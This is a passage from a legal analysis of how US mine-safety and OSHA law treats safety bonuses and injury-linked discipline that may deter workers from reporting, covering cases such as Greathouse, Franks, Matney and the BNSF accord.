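The same figure weakens the claim that the programme stopped miners from reporting injuries, since nearly half of them had apparently kept reporting until they had four. Perhaps they stopped after that. The first three injuries carried no penalty and the fourth brought only counselling and the label, but the fifth cost a miner two days' pay and put his job at risk. Miners with four injuries, like Cunningham, therefore had the most to gain by hiding the next one.

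Consol pointed to a fall in the frequency and severity of injuries. Holen and Backley had told Melick to consider this evidence to the extent that he could infer motive from the programme's effect. But recorded injuries fall both when miners take more care and when they stop reporting injuries, so the figures could not show which had happened.

Melick looked for unequal treatment, such as Consol counting one miner's injury but excusing another miner's similar injury. The miners did not claim this. They complained that Consol counted virtually every injury, however minor, and blamed the miner for virtually every one. If true, that would suggest Consol treated all miners badly, but in the same way.

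Michael Price and Joe Vacha, the two men in the drug-testing case, won on this point although the rule itself was lawful. Both sat on their mine's safety committee, and Vacha had made between 75 and 100 safety complaints to the government in six years. *(MSHA) Michael Price and Joe Vacha & UMWA v. Jim Walter Resources* (Backley, Doyle and colleagues, 1992) describes how company safety officials gave the two men "practice cups" before the test. On the day, one of those officials stood beside Vacha in the toilet stall, humming and tapping on the divider.

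Neither man could produce a sample in four hours of trying. The company had made allowances for other miners with the same difficulty, but it refused to let these two come back in the morning and dismissed them. Both took tests elsewhere the next day and passed. The Commission upheld an order giving them their jobs back, because the company had applied its rule differently to them, partly due to their safety work. The Dilworth miners had no comparable evidence that Consol had singled anyone out.

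### After *Swift*

Melick ruled for the miners in 1992, but the Commission reversed the ruling in 1994 and Melick then dismissed the case. Ezel's *Consolidation Coal Company* wrongly describes the 1992 ruling as final, on the ground that no later Commission review appears in the official index.

One employer gave up a similar programme even after the Commission's decision. In 1992 Tanoma Mining sent James Lamont a disciplinary letter, under a new accident reduction programme, after he reported four accidents in a year. The Secretary of Labor, who had declined to sue over Dilworth, took up Lamont's case, and the judge put it on hold until the Commission had decided *Swift*. Tanoma then settled, agreeing to withdraw the programme, clear Lamont's record and pay a $500 penalty instead of the $3,000 the Secretary had proposed (Feldman, 1995, *Secretary of Labor v. Tanoma Mining Company*). Neither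 side admitted liability, and with the penalty at $500, Tanoma may simply have preferred to avoid a hearing.

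## Testing a bonus by its effect on reporting

The miners at Dilworth had evidence that colleagues were hiding injuries, but the facial test excluded that evidence. Since 2014 some mine commissioners and judges have used a different test for interference, under which such evidence can decide a case. They applied it to the bonus plans at Murray Energy, where a miner kept quiet about his hurt shoulder to protect his crew's pay.

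### A two-step test

*Cecil Matney, Jr. v. Rockwell Mining, LLC* (Jordan and Baker, 2026) traces the test to *Franks and Hoy v. Emerald Coal Resources* (2014). Two miners had complained in confidence to their union safety representative about inadequate pre-shift examinations. Emerald suspended them when they refused to tell managers who had failed to do the examinations. Four of the five commissioners ruled for the miners, but for different reasons. Michael Young and Robert Cohen inferred that Emerald had a retaliatory motive. Commissioners Mary Lu Jordan and Nakamura thought the miners did not need to prove one, and adopted a two-step test proposed by the Secretary of Labor.

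The miner must first show that a reasonable miner could, in all the circumstances, see the employer's action as "tending to interfere with the exercise of protected rights". He does not have to show that the employer meant to deter anyone. The employer can then still win if it had "a legitimate and substantial reason whose importance outweighs the harm". Jordan and Nakamura added that the employer must tailor its action narrowly to that reason.

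Emerald had good reason to investigate because somebody was apparently neglecting safety examinations. But it could have asked the union's safety committeeman instead of interrogating and suspending the people who complained, so it failed the second step. A federal appeals court vacated the *Franks* decision in 2015, but several of the Commission's judges kept using the test.

In *Pepin v. Empire Iron Mining Partnership* (2016), Judge David Barbour refused to decide by effect alone and held that the Secretary must first prove that the employer had an unlawful motive connected with protected activity. He found such a motive and ruled for the miner, so employers do not always win when motive must be proved.

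Suppose a manager removes the only telephone from part of a mine to save money, and miners stop calling inspectors. Under *Franks*, the company has to show that the saving outweighs the lost calls. Under *Pepin*, the miners lose unless they prove that the manager removed the telephone because of the calls.

### The Murray Energy plans

In January 2015 Murray introduced nearly identical "Safety and Production Bonus Plans" at six underground coal mines in West Virginia and Ohio. Judge Margaret Miller described them in the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Secretary of Labor v. Monongalia County Coal Co* (2016), usually called *Greathouse* after one of the miners' representatives who complained. Each miner on a production crew could earn between $50 and $250 a shift, depending on how much coal it produced. *Brief for the Secretary of Labor*, by O'Scannlain, Nelson and colleagues,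 puts the top rate at $200. Miners who worked away from the coal face got 10% of what the production crews earned, and foremen got double.

Several events could cancel a bonus that a crew had otherwise earned.

| Event | Who lost the bonus | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| A miner was not present for the whole shift | That miner | The shift |
| A lost-time accident incapacitated a crew member during the shift | The whole crew | The shift |
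| A crew departed in a major way from production and safety standards (five mines only) | The whole crew | The bonus for that work |
| A federal inspector issued a "significant and substantial" citation, meaning one for a violation that could contribute significantly to a hazard | Every crew on that section of the mine | The day |
| An inspector issued a withdrawal order, which stops production until the operator removes the hazard, and the section's crews were responsible | Every crew on that section | Seven days |

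A production miner who left his crew to accompany an inspector also dropped to the 10% rate for that shift.

These losses could become large because many people shared them. If a section has three crews of eight miners and each miner expects a bonus of $150 per shift, a lost-time accident costs one crew $1,200, and a significant and substantial citation costs all three crews $3,600. If each miner works five shifts a week, a withdrawal order costs the section $18,000. A miner whose complaint led to that order would lose only $750, but he would have to face 23 colleagues who had each lost the same amount.

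John Forelli, the Murray vice president who designed the plans, had tried to limit the harm. He chose a bonus for each shift so that a miner who stopped to fix a hazard could earn another the next day. After the union warned that the accident rule would discourage injury reports, he added the words about incapacity during the shift. He wanted to make clear that the date of the accident mattered, not the date of the report.

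As written, the rule separated the injury from the report fairly well. A miner who was hurt but finished his shift could report the injury without costing his crew anything, at least if he was not incapacitated. But he had to finish the shift, and witnesses said that injured miners did "rough it out". Miners also understood the rule more broadly, believing that any lost-time accident cancelled everyone's bonus. A judge applying the facial test could have ignored that belief, but what reasonable miners would think matters at the first step of *Franks*.

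Miners at three of the mines voted on the plans, and two of the three rejected them. Murray introduced the plans at all six anyway.

### What Miller found

The Secretary of Labor sued on behalf of six miners' representatives. Miller applied the *Franks* test and made four findings about how the plans deterred miners.

She found that miners were under pressure from the bonuses and from their own crews to produce coal at the expense of safety. Witnesses described miners neglecting to install roof bolts or spread rock dust, the crushed stone that stops coal dust from exploding. One witness compared the bonuses to crack cocaine, because a crew that had earned one would do whatever it had to to get more.

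Miners had also become reluctant to report hazards, either to managers or to MSHA, the federal inspectorate. One man saw badly spaced roof bolts above electrical equipment and said that if he reported them, inspectors would come and the next day's bonus would be gone. Murray argued that reporting a hazard was not correlated with receiving a citation. Miller replied that inspectors are much more likely to find a hazard if somebody reports it. Suppose a complaint raises the chance of a disqualifying citation that day from 5% to 50%. In the example above, the complaint would cost the three crews 0.45 × $3,600 = $1,620 on average, before counting production lost during the inspection.

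The 10% rate discouraged miners from accompanying inspectors, although under the Mine Act a miner who does so must not lose pay. Ann Martin, who chaired the safety committee at the Harrison County Mine, testified that a young miner who used to be eager to go now preferred to stay with his crew and earn the bonus. Murray replied that nobody had lost pay, because no crew was certain of a bonus. Miller thought this would make little difference to a miner deciding whether to go.

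Fourth, she found that a miner with a lost-time injury had to choose between reporting it and getting a bonus. Levi Allen, who had heard about the hurt shoulder, said that under the plan he got three times as many calls about miners leaving work without reporting an accident.

Even the rule against major departures from safety standards could discourage reports. Allen described a crew that earned its bonus without spreading rock dust. The next crew told management, and the first crew lost its bonus. But the second crew spent so long reporting and fixing the problem that it missed its own bonus. According to O'Scannlain and colleagues, miners called people who made such reports "rats".

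Murray argued that a reasonable miner would not hide an injury for money, and that the Secretary's own witnesses, who said the bonuses had not swayed them, were the reasonable miners. Miller rejected this because those witnesses had seen the bonuses sway others. She seems right, because if a reasonable person by definition always reports, no bonus could fail the first step.

The evidence had weaknesses. The witnesses held union or safety committee posts, the union opposed the plans, and much of the testimony was second-hand. But Murray's only witness, Forelli, did not contradict the accounts of what miners had done. In the later FMSHRC decision, Jordan and Cohen found the second-hand evidence reliable partly because the miners liked the bonuses and so had no reason to invent complaints about them.

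Martin's comparison over time is more persuasive than any single anecdote. She said that requests for inspections and willingness to accompany inspectors fell under the plan and recovered after it ended. However, her mine dropped the plan in December 2015, so the recovery had lasted only about three months by the hearing in March 2016.

The Secretary also noted that the combined non-fatal injury rate at the six mines rose by 18% in 2015. This increase supports Miller's finding about rushed work better than her finding about hidden injuries. If miners were hiding more injuries, the recorded rate should have fallen, other things being equal. Either actual injuries rose by more than 18%, or the plans did not suppress many reports.

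### Why Murray's reasons failed

At the second step, Murray said it had introduced the plans to improve safety and production. Miller accepted that Murray wanted more coal and had a right to encourage production. But Forelli could not show that the plans worked. He had commissioned two statistical analyses of production, and both were inconclusive. He also reviewed safety reports from before and after the plans began and saw no clear pattern. Miller held that such uncertain benefits did not outweigh the harm to miners' rights.

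It is less clear what would have happened if Murray had proved that output rose by 10%, because neither Miller nor the commissioners explained how to weigh extra coal against unreported injuries. The requirement of narrow tailoring is easier to apply. Murray could have kept its reward for output while paying miners their crew's full bonus when they accompanied inspectors and removing the penalties for accidents and citations. Crews would still have had a reason to hurry, but an injury report or a complaint would no longer have cancelled a bonus outright.

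Arbitrators had already ended the plans at the other mines, so Miller ordered Murray to withdraw them at the three where they were still running. She set a penalty of $25,000 a mine, or $150,000 in total, although the Secretary had asked for $20,000 a mine. At the top rate of $250 a miner per shift, a crew of eight could earn $25,000 in bonuses in 13 shifts. The union later asked the Commission to compensate miners who had lost bonuses, but the Commission refused because the union had not given Miller evidence of those losses.

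Murray had wanted Miller to use an older test from *Feagins v. Decker Coal* (2001), in which a challenge to an accident-linked bonus failed. That test requires the miner to prove either that the employer intended to damage or deny protected rights, or that exercising a right was "the acknowledged cause of damage" to the miner. Most of Murray's terms would probably pass, because Murray could say that the accident, not the report, cancelled the bonus, much as Consol had argued at Dilworth.

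The 10% rate looks harder to defend, even under *Feagins*. A production miner who accompanied an inspector moved to the lower rate because he had left his crew to do so, and nobody disputed that the plans worked this way. Murray's best reply would be that the move didn't harm the miner, since his crew might have earned nothing.

Miller declined to use the *Feagins* test because the Commission had since moved towards judging interference by its effect. She also distinguished *Swift*, partly because she thought there was no evidence in that case that reporting had actually been harmed. However, the Dilworth miners had testified to four unreported accidents.

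### A tied Commission

Murray appealed to the Commission, which had four members when it decided the case in June 2018. Jordan and Cohen would have applied *Franks* and upheld Miller's ruling, while William Althen and Young would have reversed it for lack of any proof of motive.

When the Commission ties, the judge's decision stands as if affirmed, so Murray still lost. But neither test had a majority, and a single judge's decision does not bind the Commission. A different judge could therefore have later applied the *Pepin* test to a similar bonus.

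In 2016, Commissioners Althen and Young upheld another judge's use of *Franks* in *Marshall County Coal*, a case about a different Murray policy. Miners may complain confidentially to MSHA, but Murray required anyone who did so to make the same complaint to management, which defeated the purpose of confidentiality. All five commissioners then sitting agreed that the judge had not been wrong to use *Franks*, but no majority adopted it as the correct test. O'Scannlain and colleagues complained that Althen and Young never explained why they would not accept *Franks* two years later. Cohen had moved the other way, since he had relied on motive in *Franks* itself.

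The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the *Marshall County* decision in 2019 but did not decide whether *Franks* was the right test. The same court dismissed Murray's appeal over the bonus plans, No. 18-1196, on 17 January 2020, as Jordan and Baker note, so *Greathouse* produced no appellate ruling on the question either.

### What "because" requires

Section 105(c) forbids interference with miners' rights "because of the exercise by such miner" of a right. Althen and Young pointed out that "because" appears four times in the sentence. Dictionaries define it as "for the reason that", and everyone agreed that it requires motive in discrimination claims. Althen and Young saw no basis for reading the word differently in interference claims. Congress could also have banned interference without mentioning causes, as it had in the National Labor Relations Act, which protects union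 activity.

Taken literally, though, the sentence covers only rights that a miner has already exercised. Jordan and Cohen imagine a new mine that offers a bonus to miners who never complain to inspectors. On that reading, the bonus would be lawful. Murray's lawyer first told the Commission at the hearing that such a plan would be interference. He then conceded that it would not be under his own test, because no miner had yet complained.

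Althen and Young avoided this result by counting an employer's wish to prevent future complaints as a motive. That is sensible, but it also departs from the literal wording, because "such miner" has not yet exercised any right. So they disagreed with Jordan and Cohen about how far to depart from that wording.

Jordan and Cohen relied on the word "otherwise", which comes just before "interfere" in the statute. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court had read similar wording as covering the effects of an action even without a discriminatory motive. Althen and Young replied that the housing case concerned policies that fall more heavily on one racial group than another, a disparity that plaintiffs normally have to prove with statistics. The miners had no comparable group and no statistics.

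Jordan and Cohen also argued that if interference always required retaliation, the ban on interference would add nothing to the ban on discrimination. Althen and Young thought it would still cover threats and similar conduct that stops short of dismissal or demotion.

A Senate report on the Mine Act is more directly relevant to bonuses, because it lists "promises of benefit" among the subtler forms of interference that Congress wanted to prevent. This is good evidence that a bonus can be unlawful, but weaker evidence that motive is irrelevant, since an employer can promise a benefit in order to stop people complaining.

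O'Scannlain and colleagues tried to show that "because" need not refer to anyone's motive. Cooks in a small kitchen may interfere with each other because they work close together, without meaning to. In the same way, a miner who accompanied an inspector lost money because he exercised a right, whatever Murray intended. The argument works less well for a miner who never reports his injury, since he has not exercised a right that could be the cause of anything.

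Althen and Young have the better argument on the wording alone, though the statute is less clear than they claimed. The case for *Franks* rests more on the Mine Act's purpose. A miner who ignores a loose roof to keep a $150 bonus leaves his crew in the same danger whether Murray meant to discourage reports or only to raise production. An employer that cares only about output may never have thought about safety complaints, and a motive test would then allow its bonus plan no matter how many reports the plan suppressed.

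Althen and Young answered that judges can infer motive from circumstances, and that the Secretary might have proved even Murray's motive that way. Before the plans began, the union had warned Murray that the plans would make miners less willing to use their rights. The warning shows that Murray knew of the risk, but not that it wanted the result. The Secretary told the Commission that he had no evidence of motive to offer.

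They also feared that *Franks* could make almost any incentive plan unlawful. A miner might claim interference because he took a supervisor's criticism of his slow work as a hint to skip the rock dusting. Jordan and Cohen denied that every production bonus would fail, and the reasonable-miner standard should defeat the slow-work claim. The worry about bonuses is more serious because most rewards for speed give workers some reason not to stop and report a problem. Under *Franks*, an employer may often have to prove that its bonus does enough good to justify its effect on reporting.

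### The law after *Loper Bright* and *Matney*

In 2018 Jordan and Cohen found section 105(c) ambiguous and deferred to the Secretary's interpretation because it was reasonable, under the doctrine of *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's reasoning persuasive, but cannot adopt its reading just because the statute is unclear and the reading is reasonable.

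This removes the easiest way to defend the *Franks* test on appeal, though it does not make the test wrong. O'Scannlain and colleagues had told the D.C. Circuit that Murray could win on the statute's wording only if it unambiguously ruled out the Secretary's reading. An employer in Murray's position would now only have to persuade the court that its own reading was better.

On 13 July 2026 Jordan and Baker adopted *Franks* as the Commission's test in *Matney*, without relying on deference. They read "because of" as simple causation, which does not require intent, and drew on Congress's wish to encourage miners to take part in enforcing the Act.

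*Matney* was about dust exposure rather than a bonus. Cecil Matney, a foreman with black lung disease, had a right to work where the air contained no more than 0.5 milligrams of breathable dust per cubic metre. Rockwell Mining kept him in a dustier job because he was valuable there. When he wore a dust monitor, managers gave him cleaner tasks or sent him to sit in fresh air, but three samples still exceeded the limit. On other days, managers sometimes left his crew short-staffed, and he did the dusty work himself.

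The trial judge ruled that this was discrimination, although he found that Matney's use of his rights had not motivated Rockwell. Jordan and Baker upheld the result, but on the ground that it was interference. A reasonable miner would think that misleading samples and short crews interfered with the right to cleaner air. Rockwell's reason did not outweigh the harm, since another qualified miner could do Matney's job and later did it.

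Nobody dissented. The chair, Marco Rajkovich, agreed that Rockwell had broken the law, but he thought it was a discrimination case and that the judge had overlooked evidence of motive. He argued that Rockwell would have had no reason to arrange misleading samples for a miner without Matney's rights. He therefore did not choose between the interference tests, though he noted that no earlier Commission majority and no federal appeals court had explicitly endorsed *Franks*.

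His analysis of motive suggests that *Matney* might have had the same result under *Pepin*. The Murray plans better show how the choice of test can decide a case, because the Secretary had strong evidence of deterrence and none of motive. On the same evidence, Murray should now lose before any of the Commission's judges. Miners under a programme like Dilworth's could also bring an interference claim and rely on testimony about hidden injuries.

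Only two commissioners voted for that position. The Mine Act provides for five commissioners, but three sat in *Matney*, which was enough to decide the case in July 2026. Two new members who shared Althen and Young's view could restore the motive requirement if Rajkovich joined them.

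## Applying workplace regulators' rules on incentives

Most American employers outside mining answer to OSHA, not the Mine Commission, for how they treat injured staff. Under OSHA's regulations on injury records, an employer must not dismiss "or in any manner discriminate against" an employee for reporting a work-related injury or illness (29 CFR 1904.35(b)(1)(iv)). The rule doesn't mention bonuses, so an employer that wants to pay one for a month without injuries has to look at OSHA's guidance, which was strict in 2012 and 2016 and has been looser since 2018.

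### OSHA's changing position

Four years before OSHA wrote the rule, Richard Fairfax, one of its senior officials, described four practices that could violate section 11(c) or, on the railways, the FRSA (*Employer Safety Incentive and Disincentive Policies and Practices*, 2012). Some employers disciplined everyone who got hurt, whatever the circumstances. Some punished injured workers for reporting late or in the wrong way, and some punished them for breaking a safety rule that managers ignored when nobody got hurt. Others offered prizes or bonuses that a worker or team would lose by reporting an injury.

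Fairfax said that disciplining employees for every injury, regardless of fault, directly violates the law. By that standard, Consol's programme at Dilworth Mine would probably have been unlawful, although the Mine Commission had upheld the programme's wording in 1994 under a different statute. Fairfax was also wary of vague rules, such as a duty to "maintain situational awareness", because an employer can accuse almost anyone who trips of breaking one. He told investigators to check whether the employer enforced such a rule when no one was injured.

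Fairfax asked whether a bonus was large enough that losing it might dissuade a reasonable worker from reporting. He took that standard from a 2006 Supreme Court case, *Burlington Northern v. White*. He thought team bonuses were especially likely to suppress reports, since an injured worker may not want to cost colleagues money. He preferred small rewards for taking part in safety work, such as T-shirts for safety committee members.

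OSHA published the rule in May 2016 and began enforcing it that December. The rule lets OSHA issue a citation and propose a fine, as it would for a missing guard rail, instead of suing in court as section 11(c) requires. The employer can contest the citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), a separate tribunal.

OSHA mainly wanted accurate injury statistics. In the preamble, quoted by the legal publishing site JD Supra, it warned that carelessly structured incentive programmes could discourage reporting "without improving workplace safety". OSHA (2016) also repeated there that recording an injury does not mean that the employer or the employee was at fault. A bonus that depends on the injury log will therefore sometimes penalise employees for injuries that were no one's fault.

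*Interpretation of 1904.35(b)(1)(i) and (iv)* (Dougherty, 2016) explained in October 2016 how OSHA would enforce the rule. OSHA had to prove that an employee reported an injury or illness, that the employer took action that would deter a reasonable employee from reporting accurately, and that the employer did so because of the report. Giving someone "points" that could lead to later discipline counted as such action. Withholding a substantial prize simply because an employee reported an injury, without considering how the injury happened, would probably break the rule.

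In October 2018, under a new administration, Stille replaced that presumption with a more permissive one, under which rate-based programmes are lawful unless the employer runs them in a way that discourages reporting. OSHA's regional offices must also consult its national enforcement staff before citing an employer over an incentive programme or a drug test. *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote for employers, points out that OSHA left both the rule and its preamble unchanged.

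The 2018 position still seems to stand. The government's online text of the regulation, eCFR's *Employee involvement*, had the same wording on 6 August 2026 and listed no amendment since May 2017. Sidley's *OSHA Schedules Public Hearings on Deregulatory Proposals* (2026) reports that OSHA proposed more than 20 deregulatory changes in summer 2025 and scheduled hearings on them starting in August 2026. The recordkeeping changes described in Safety+Health's *In deregulation push, OSHA publishes one final rule and 25 proposed rules* concern Covid-19 and musculoskeletal disorders, not retaliation.

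According to the law firm Orr & Reno (2026), OSHA also planned to publish new procedures in September 2026 for handling whistleblowers' retaliation complaints. Judging by their title, they cover how OSHA processes complaints, not how it judges bonuses.

In August 2026 OSHA still published the 2018 memo without an archive notice, but it had archived Fairfax's memo with a warning that it may no longer represent OSHA policy. Most of Fairfax's advice on discipline is still compatible with the 2018 memo, which also favours employers that enforce safety rules evenly.

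### The 2018 test in steps

Stille did not set out the test as a sequence, but an employer can apply it by answering these questions in order.

1. What did the action penalise? A programme that only rewards people for reporting hazards or near misses is always lawful under the rule. If someone lost money or received a warning, the employer has to establish whether the trigger was a reported injury or a broken safety rule.
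2. Was the purpose to promote safety? The action breaks the rule only if the employer took it to penalise a report and not to promote safety and health. It helps the employer if it enforces its safety rules whether or not anyone reports an injury.
3. If a reported injury cost someone a prize or bonus, had the employer taken adequate precautions to ensure that staff felt free to report? If it had, OSHA will not issue a citation.

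Stille gives three examples of precautions that would probably offset a programme's deterrent effect on reporting. The employer could reward employees for identifying unsafe conditions. It could train everyone on their right and duty to report and on its policy against retaliation. It could accurately measure how willing employees are to report injuries. Merely telling employees that they are free to report may not be enough, particularly if they would lose a substantial reward by reporting.

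An employer can have a good purpose and still take inadequate precautions. Suppose it sincerely wants fewer injuries and pays each worker $1,000 for a year without an injury, but does nothing else. Its purpose seems acceptable under the memo because it did not set out to penalise reports. But the bonus probably discourages reporting, which the memo also forbids. Stille did not explain whether the employer's purpose or the bonus's effect should prevail.

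If OSHA issued a citation, OSHRC would have to decide the point from the rule itself, because the commission does not treat OSHA's internal guidance as law. It repeated this in its *Remand Order* (2020), in a case against the US Postal Service.

OSHA might also try a neighbouring provision, 1904.35(b)(1)(i), which requires a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries. A procedure is not reasonable if it would deter a reasonable employee from reporting accurately. Dougherty gave the example of requiring a report in person from someone too badly hurt to come in. Like the Mine Commission's interference test, this test is based on effect, but it covers matters such as deadlines and whom to tell, and a bonus isn't obviously part of a reporting procedure.

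### A prize draw, a hazard bonus and a drug test

Dougherty imagined an employer that promises to raffle a $500 gift card at the end of every month in which nobody misses work through injury. One employee reports such an injury, and the employer cancels the draw without asking how the injury happened. Cancelling the draw would probably have broken the rule in 2016. Under the 2018 test, OSHA would not cite an employer that had taken adequate precautions. An employer that had only put up a poster encouraging reports would still risk a citation, especially if the prize was substantial.

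It is hard to say whether a $500 prize is substantial. With 50 people in the draw, each ticket is worth $10 on average. If an injured worker who conceals her injury has a one-in-five chance of being caught, and she cares only about her own ticket, any penalty above $40 makes reporting cheaper. If she cares equally about everyone's tickets, the penalty has to exceed $2,000. The prize therefore looks trivial if OSHA considers only the injured worker's share, but not if it considers what her colleagues would lose, as Fairfax thought it should.

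The employer could instead hold the draw in any month when everyone wore hard hats and followed the other safety rules. Dougherty accepted this approach, and it should pass the 2018 test too. But if supervisors only check for hard hats after somebody reports an injury, the draw again depends on reports.

Bonuses for reporting hazards are the easiest case, because OSHA encouraged them in 2012 and 2016 and has treated them as always permissible since 2018. They can also encourage near-miss reports, which this rule does not protect. But paying a bonus does not excuse retaliation elsewhere. An employer that gives one worker a $25 gift card for spotting a frayed cable may not discipline another for reporting that it shocked him.

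Dougherty's example for drug testing is a crane accident that injures several people nearby but not the operator. The employer may test everyone whose conduct could have contributed to the accident, including the operator. If it tests only the people who reported injuries, it probably breaks the rule. The 2018 memo keeps this principle and applies it to incidents that could have harmed employees, including near misses. Employers may also test at random, or under state workers' compensation law or other federal law.

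Dougherty also thought that drug testing someone who reported a repetitive strain injury would probably be unlawful, since drugs could not have caused it. Because Stille did not repeat this example, employers have more room to argue that such testing is lawful, but a test that cannot reveal the cause of an injury is hard to defend as a way of investigating it.

### Whether precautions can offset lost money

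Jordan Barab, who was a senior OSHA official when the agency issued the Fairfax memo, criticized the 2018 memo soon after its release. He described a worker who cuts his hand on an unguarded machine the day before a draw for a riding mower. The worker does not want his colleagues to miss out on the prize, so he hides his hand in his pocket and tells the clinic he cut it while working on his car. Barab thought that even if OSHA discovered all this, the employer would escape a citation by showing that it had run a training course or rewarded people for attending safety meetings.

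That goes a little too far, because the precautions must be adequate and OSHA could treat the hidden cut as evidence that they were not. But his basic objection is strong. In the formula for when a worker gains by hiding an injury, a worker who reports loses the bonus, B. A reward for spotting hazards doesn't reduce that loss, because the worker can collect the reward whether or not he reports his cut. A statement encouraging him to report doesn't reduce it either.

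Training can reduce other deterrents to reporting. An assurance that she would not lose her job for reporting could matter more to a worker than a small bonus, if training convinced her of it. She would still lose the bonus, though, and her colleagues might still blame her for losing theirs. Measuring employees' willingness to report seems the most useful precaution, but only if the employer reduces or drops the bonus when it finds that people are keeping quiet.

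Employers reply that a safety programme exists to reduce injuries, so they can legitimately measure injuries and reward people for having fewer. They add that a worker can attend every training session and remain careless. OSHA has accepted part of this argument. Fairfax said that OSHA appreciated employers' use of safety as a management measure. In July 2012 David Michaels, then head of OSHA, assured a manufacturers' association that OSHA did not consider all incentive programmes improper, according to PMPA's *OSHA Memorandum on Safety Incentive Disincentive Policies-Update* (2021).

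Michaels doubted that prizes prevent injuries at all. Barab quotes him as saying, "No one avoids getting hurt simply to get a prize". That is probably too strong, since the NIOSH researchers who visited coal mines noted that group bonuses can lead workers to watch out for one another. But employers had not shown that the benefit was large. SHRM, the human resources association, reported that Barab told an advisory committee in November 2012 that OSHA had asked employers for statistics or studies showing that rate-based programmes improve safety and had received none. This account is old and comes from only one side.

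The employers' argument is sound for measuring injuries but weaker for paying bonuses, because bonuses can give staff a reason to hide injuries. An employer can avoid much of this problem by rewarding outcomes that are hard to hide. For example, if an incident would cost someone a $1,000 bonus and concealing it carries a 95% chance of discovery, a penalty of about $53 on top of the lost bonus is enough to make concealment unprofitable.

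### Managers' pay as evidence

OSHA can use a bonus as evidence of motive without claiming that the bonus itself is unlawful. In 2017 the Postal Service suspended two mail carriers in Pittsburgh shortly after they reported injuries. One had hurt himself lifting a sack of mail, and a dog had bitten the other. Both kept working and being paid, but the suspensions could count towards heavier discipline later. OSHA cited the Postal Service under the 2016 rule and proposed a fine of $5,432.

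The managers involved were eligible for performance pay. The Secretary of Labor argued that this gave them a reason to discipline the carriers, though he did not allege that the pay plan broke the rule. The Postal Service called the argument a "fishing expedition" aimed at its incentive programmes.

Judge Keith Bell agreed that even a paper suspension could deter a reasonable employee, but he found no retaliation. OSHRC sent the case back because he had not explained why he believed the acting manager about the lifting injury. The manager said the carrier had demonstrated a bad lifting technique, and the carrier denied it. In the *Supplemental Decision on Remand*, which became OSHRC's final order, Bell found the manager credible and ruled for the Postal Service again. A pay plan may give a manager a reason to want fewer reports, but OSHA still has to prove that he acted for that reason.

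The Postal Service had also argued that section 11(c) was the only tool Congress had given OSHA against retaliation, which would have made the 2016 rule invalid. Bell rejected this for the reasons another judge, William Coleman, had given in December 2018 in OSHRC's *Order Granting Secretary's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. Coleman relied partly on *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court has since abolished, so another employer could revive the argument. OSHA would still have a good answer, because Congress expressly authorised it to issue regulations requiring accurate injury records.

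### Railways and the BNSF accord

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) also regulates railways. Its regulation 49 CFR 225.33 requires railways to adopt a written plan for reporting accidents and injuries accurately. The plan must include a policy against harassing or intimidating anyone to discourage them from reporting or getting medical treatment. It must also include procedures for making complaints and disciplining offenders, including managers.

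A supervisor who presses a conductor not to report a sprain would clearly break such a policy, but a points scheme that covers the whole workforce might not, because the regulation targets harassment and intimidation meant to discourage reports. The FRSA is broader because it forbids discrimination due even in part to an injury report. Fairfax told OSHA's staff that they could also refer a railway to the FRA if its bonuses led to unrecorded injuries.

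The U.S. Department of Labor's *BNSF Railway Co. signs accord with US Labor Departments OSHA* reports that OSHA received 1,206 complaints under the FRSA between August 2007 and September 2012, and that more than 60% alleged retaliation for reporting an injury. It also announces an agreement with BNSF, the railway that dismissed Daniel Monohon after he objected to seatbelts. OSHA alleged that several BNSF policies violated the FRSA and discouraged employees from reporting injuries. BNSF denied wrongdoing but signed the accord in January 2013.

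BNSF gave employees points for on-the-job injuries and used the points to select people for its Employee Review Process, which meant more safety counselling and operations testing. More tests give a worker more chances to fail, even if he is just as careful. A worker who fails 2% of tests has about an 18% chance of failing at least one in a year with 10 tests (1 − 0.98^10), and about a 55% chance in a year with 40.

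The release and the text of the agreement, OSHA's *Accord Regarding BNSF Policies*, set out these changes.

| BNSF policy | Before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Probation after a serious rule violation | 36 months instead of 12 if the employee had an on-duty injury in the previous five years | Injuries no longer affect the length; BNSF shortened 136 employees' probations |
| Personal Performance Index | Points for on-the-job injuries | BNSF stopped using the index by 31 August 2012 |
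| Employee Review Process | Injuries could lead to enrolment | Reporting an injury cannot be the reason for enrolment; BNSF removed about 400 workers |
| Discipline related to an incident in which the employee reported an injury | No additional review | A senior manager and a company lawyer review the case before BNSF imposes discipline |

BNSF also agreed to train managers on the FRSA and made settlement offers in 36 individual cases.

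The accord removed the direct penalties for injuries, but reporting an injury could still lead indirectly to enrolment in the Employee Review Process. Under the new criteria, BNSF could enrol people after a failed safety test, an equipment incident caused by human error or a disciplinary event. If a worker's injury report revealed that she had broken a rule, BNSF could discipline her for the breach and then enrol her because of the discipline. The extra review of such cases makes this less likely. An employee enrolled within six months of reporting an injury can also ask a general manager to reconsider the decision, though everyone who carries out these reviews works for BNSF.

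BNSF's points resembled the steps at Dilworth Mine, except that OSHA could rely on the FRSA's contributing-factor test. BNSF settled, so no tribunal decided whether the policies were lawful. The parties agreed not to use the settlement as evidence in other cases, but OSHA kept its power to act on later complaints. In June 2015 it ordered BNSF to reinstate a conductor and pay him $536,063 after finding that the railway had retaliated against him for reporting a knee injury, as described in OSHA's *Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway must reinstate injured conductor* (2015).

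## Finding the reason for an individual's discipline in United States law

Suppose a railway conductor breaks her wrist jumping from a slowly moving wagon and reports how it happened. The railway forbids staff to get off moving equipment, but nobody saw her jump, so managers learn of the breach from her report. A month later they dismiss her, citing the breach. The railway has no points scheme or safety bonus. The rule against jumping is sensible and her report is protected, so a tribunal has to decide whether the railway dismissed her for jumping or for reporting the injury. Her chances depend on which statute covers her and, under the railway statute, partly on where she sues.

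### Two stages under the railway statute

The FRSA uses the procedure of AIR-21, an aviation law passed in 2000. The conductor must first show that she made a protected report, that the railway knew about it, that the railway took action against her, and that her report was a contributing factor in that action. Nobody would dispute the first three points.

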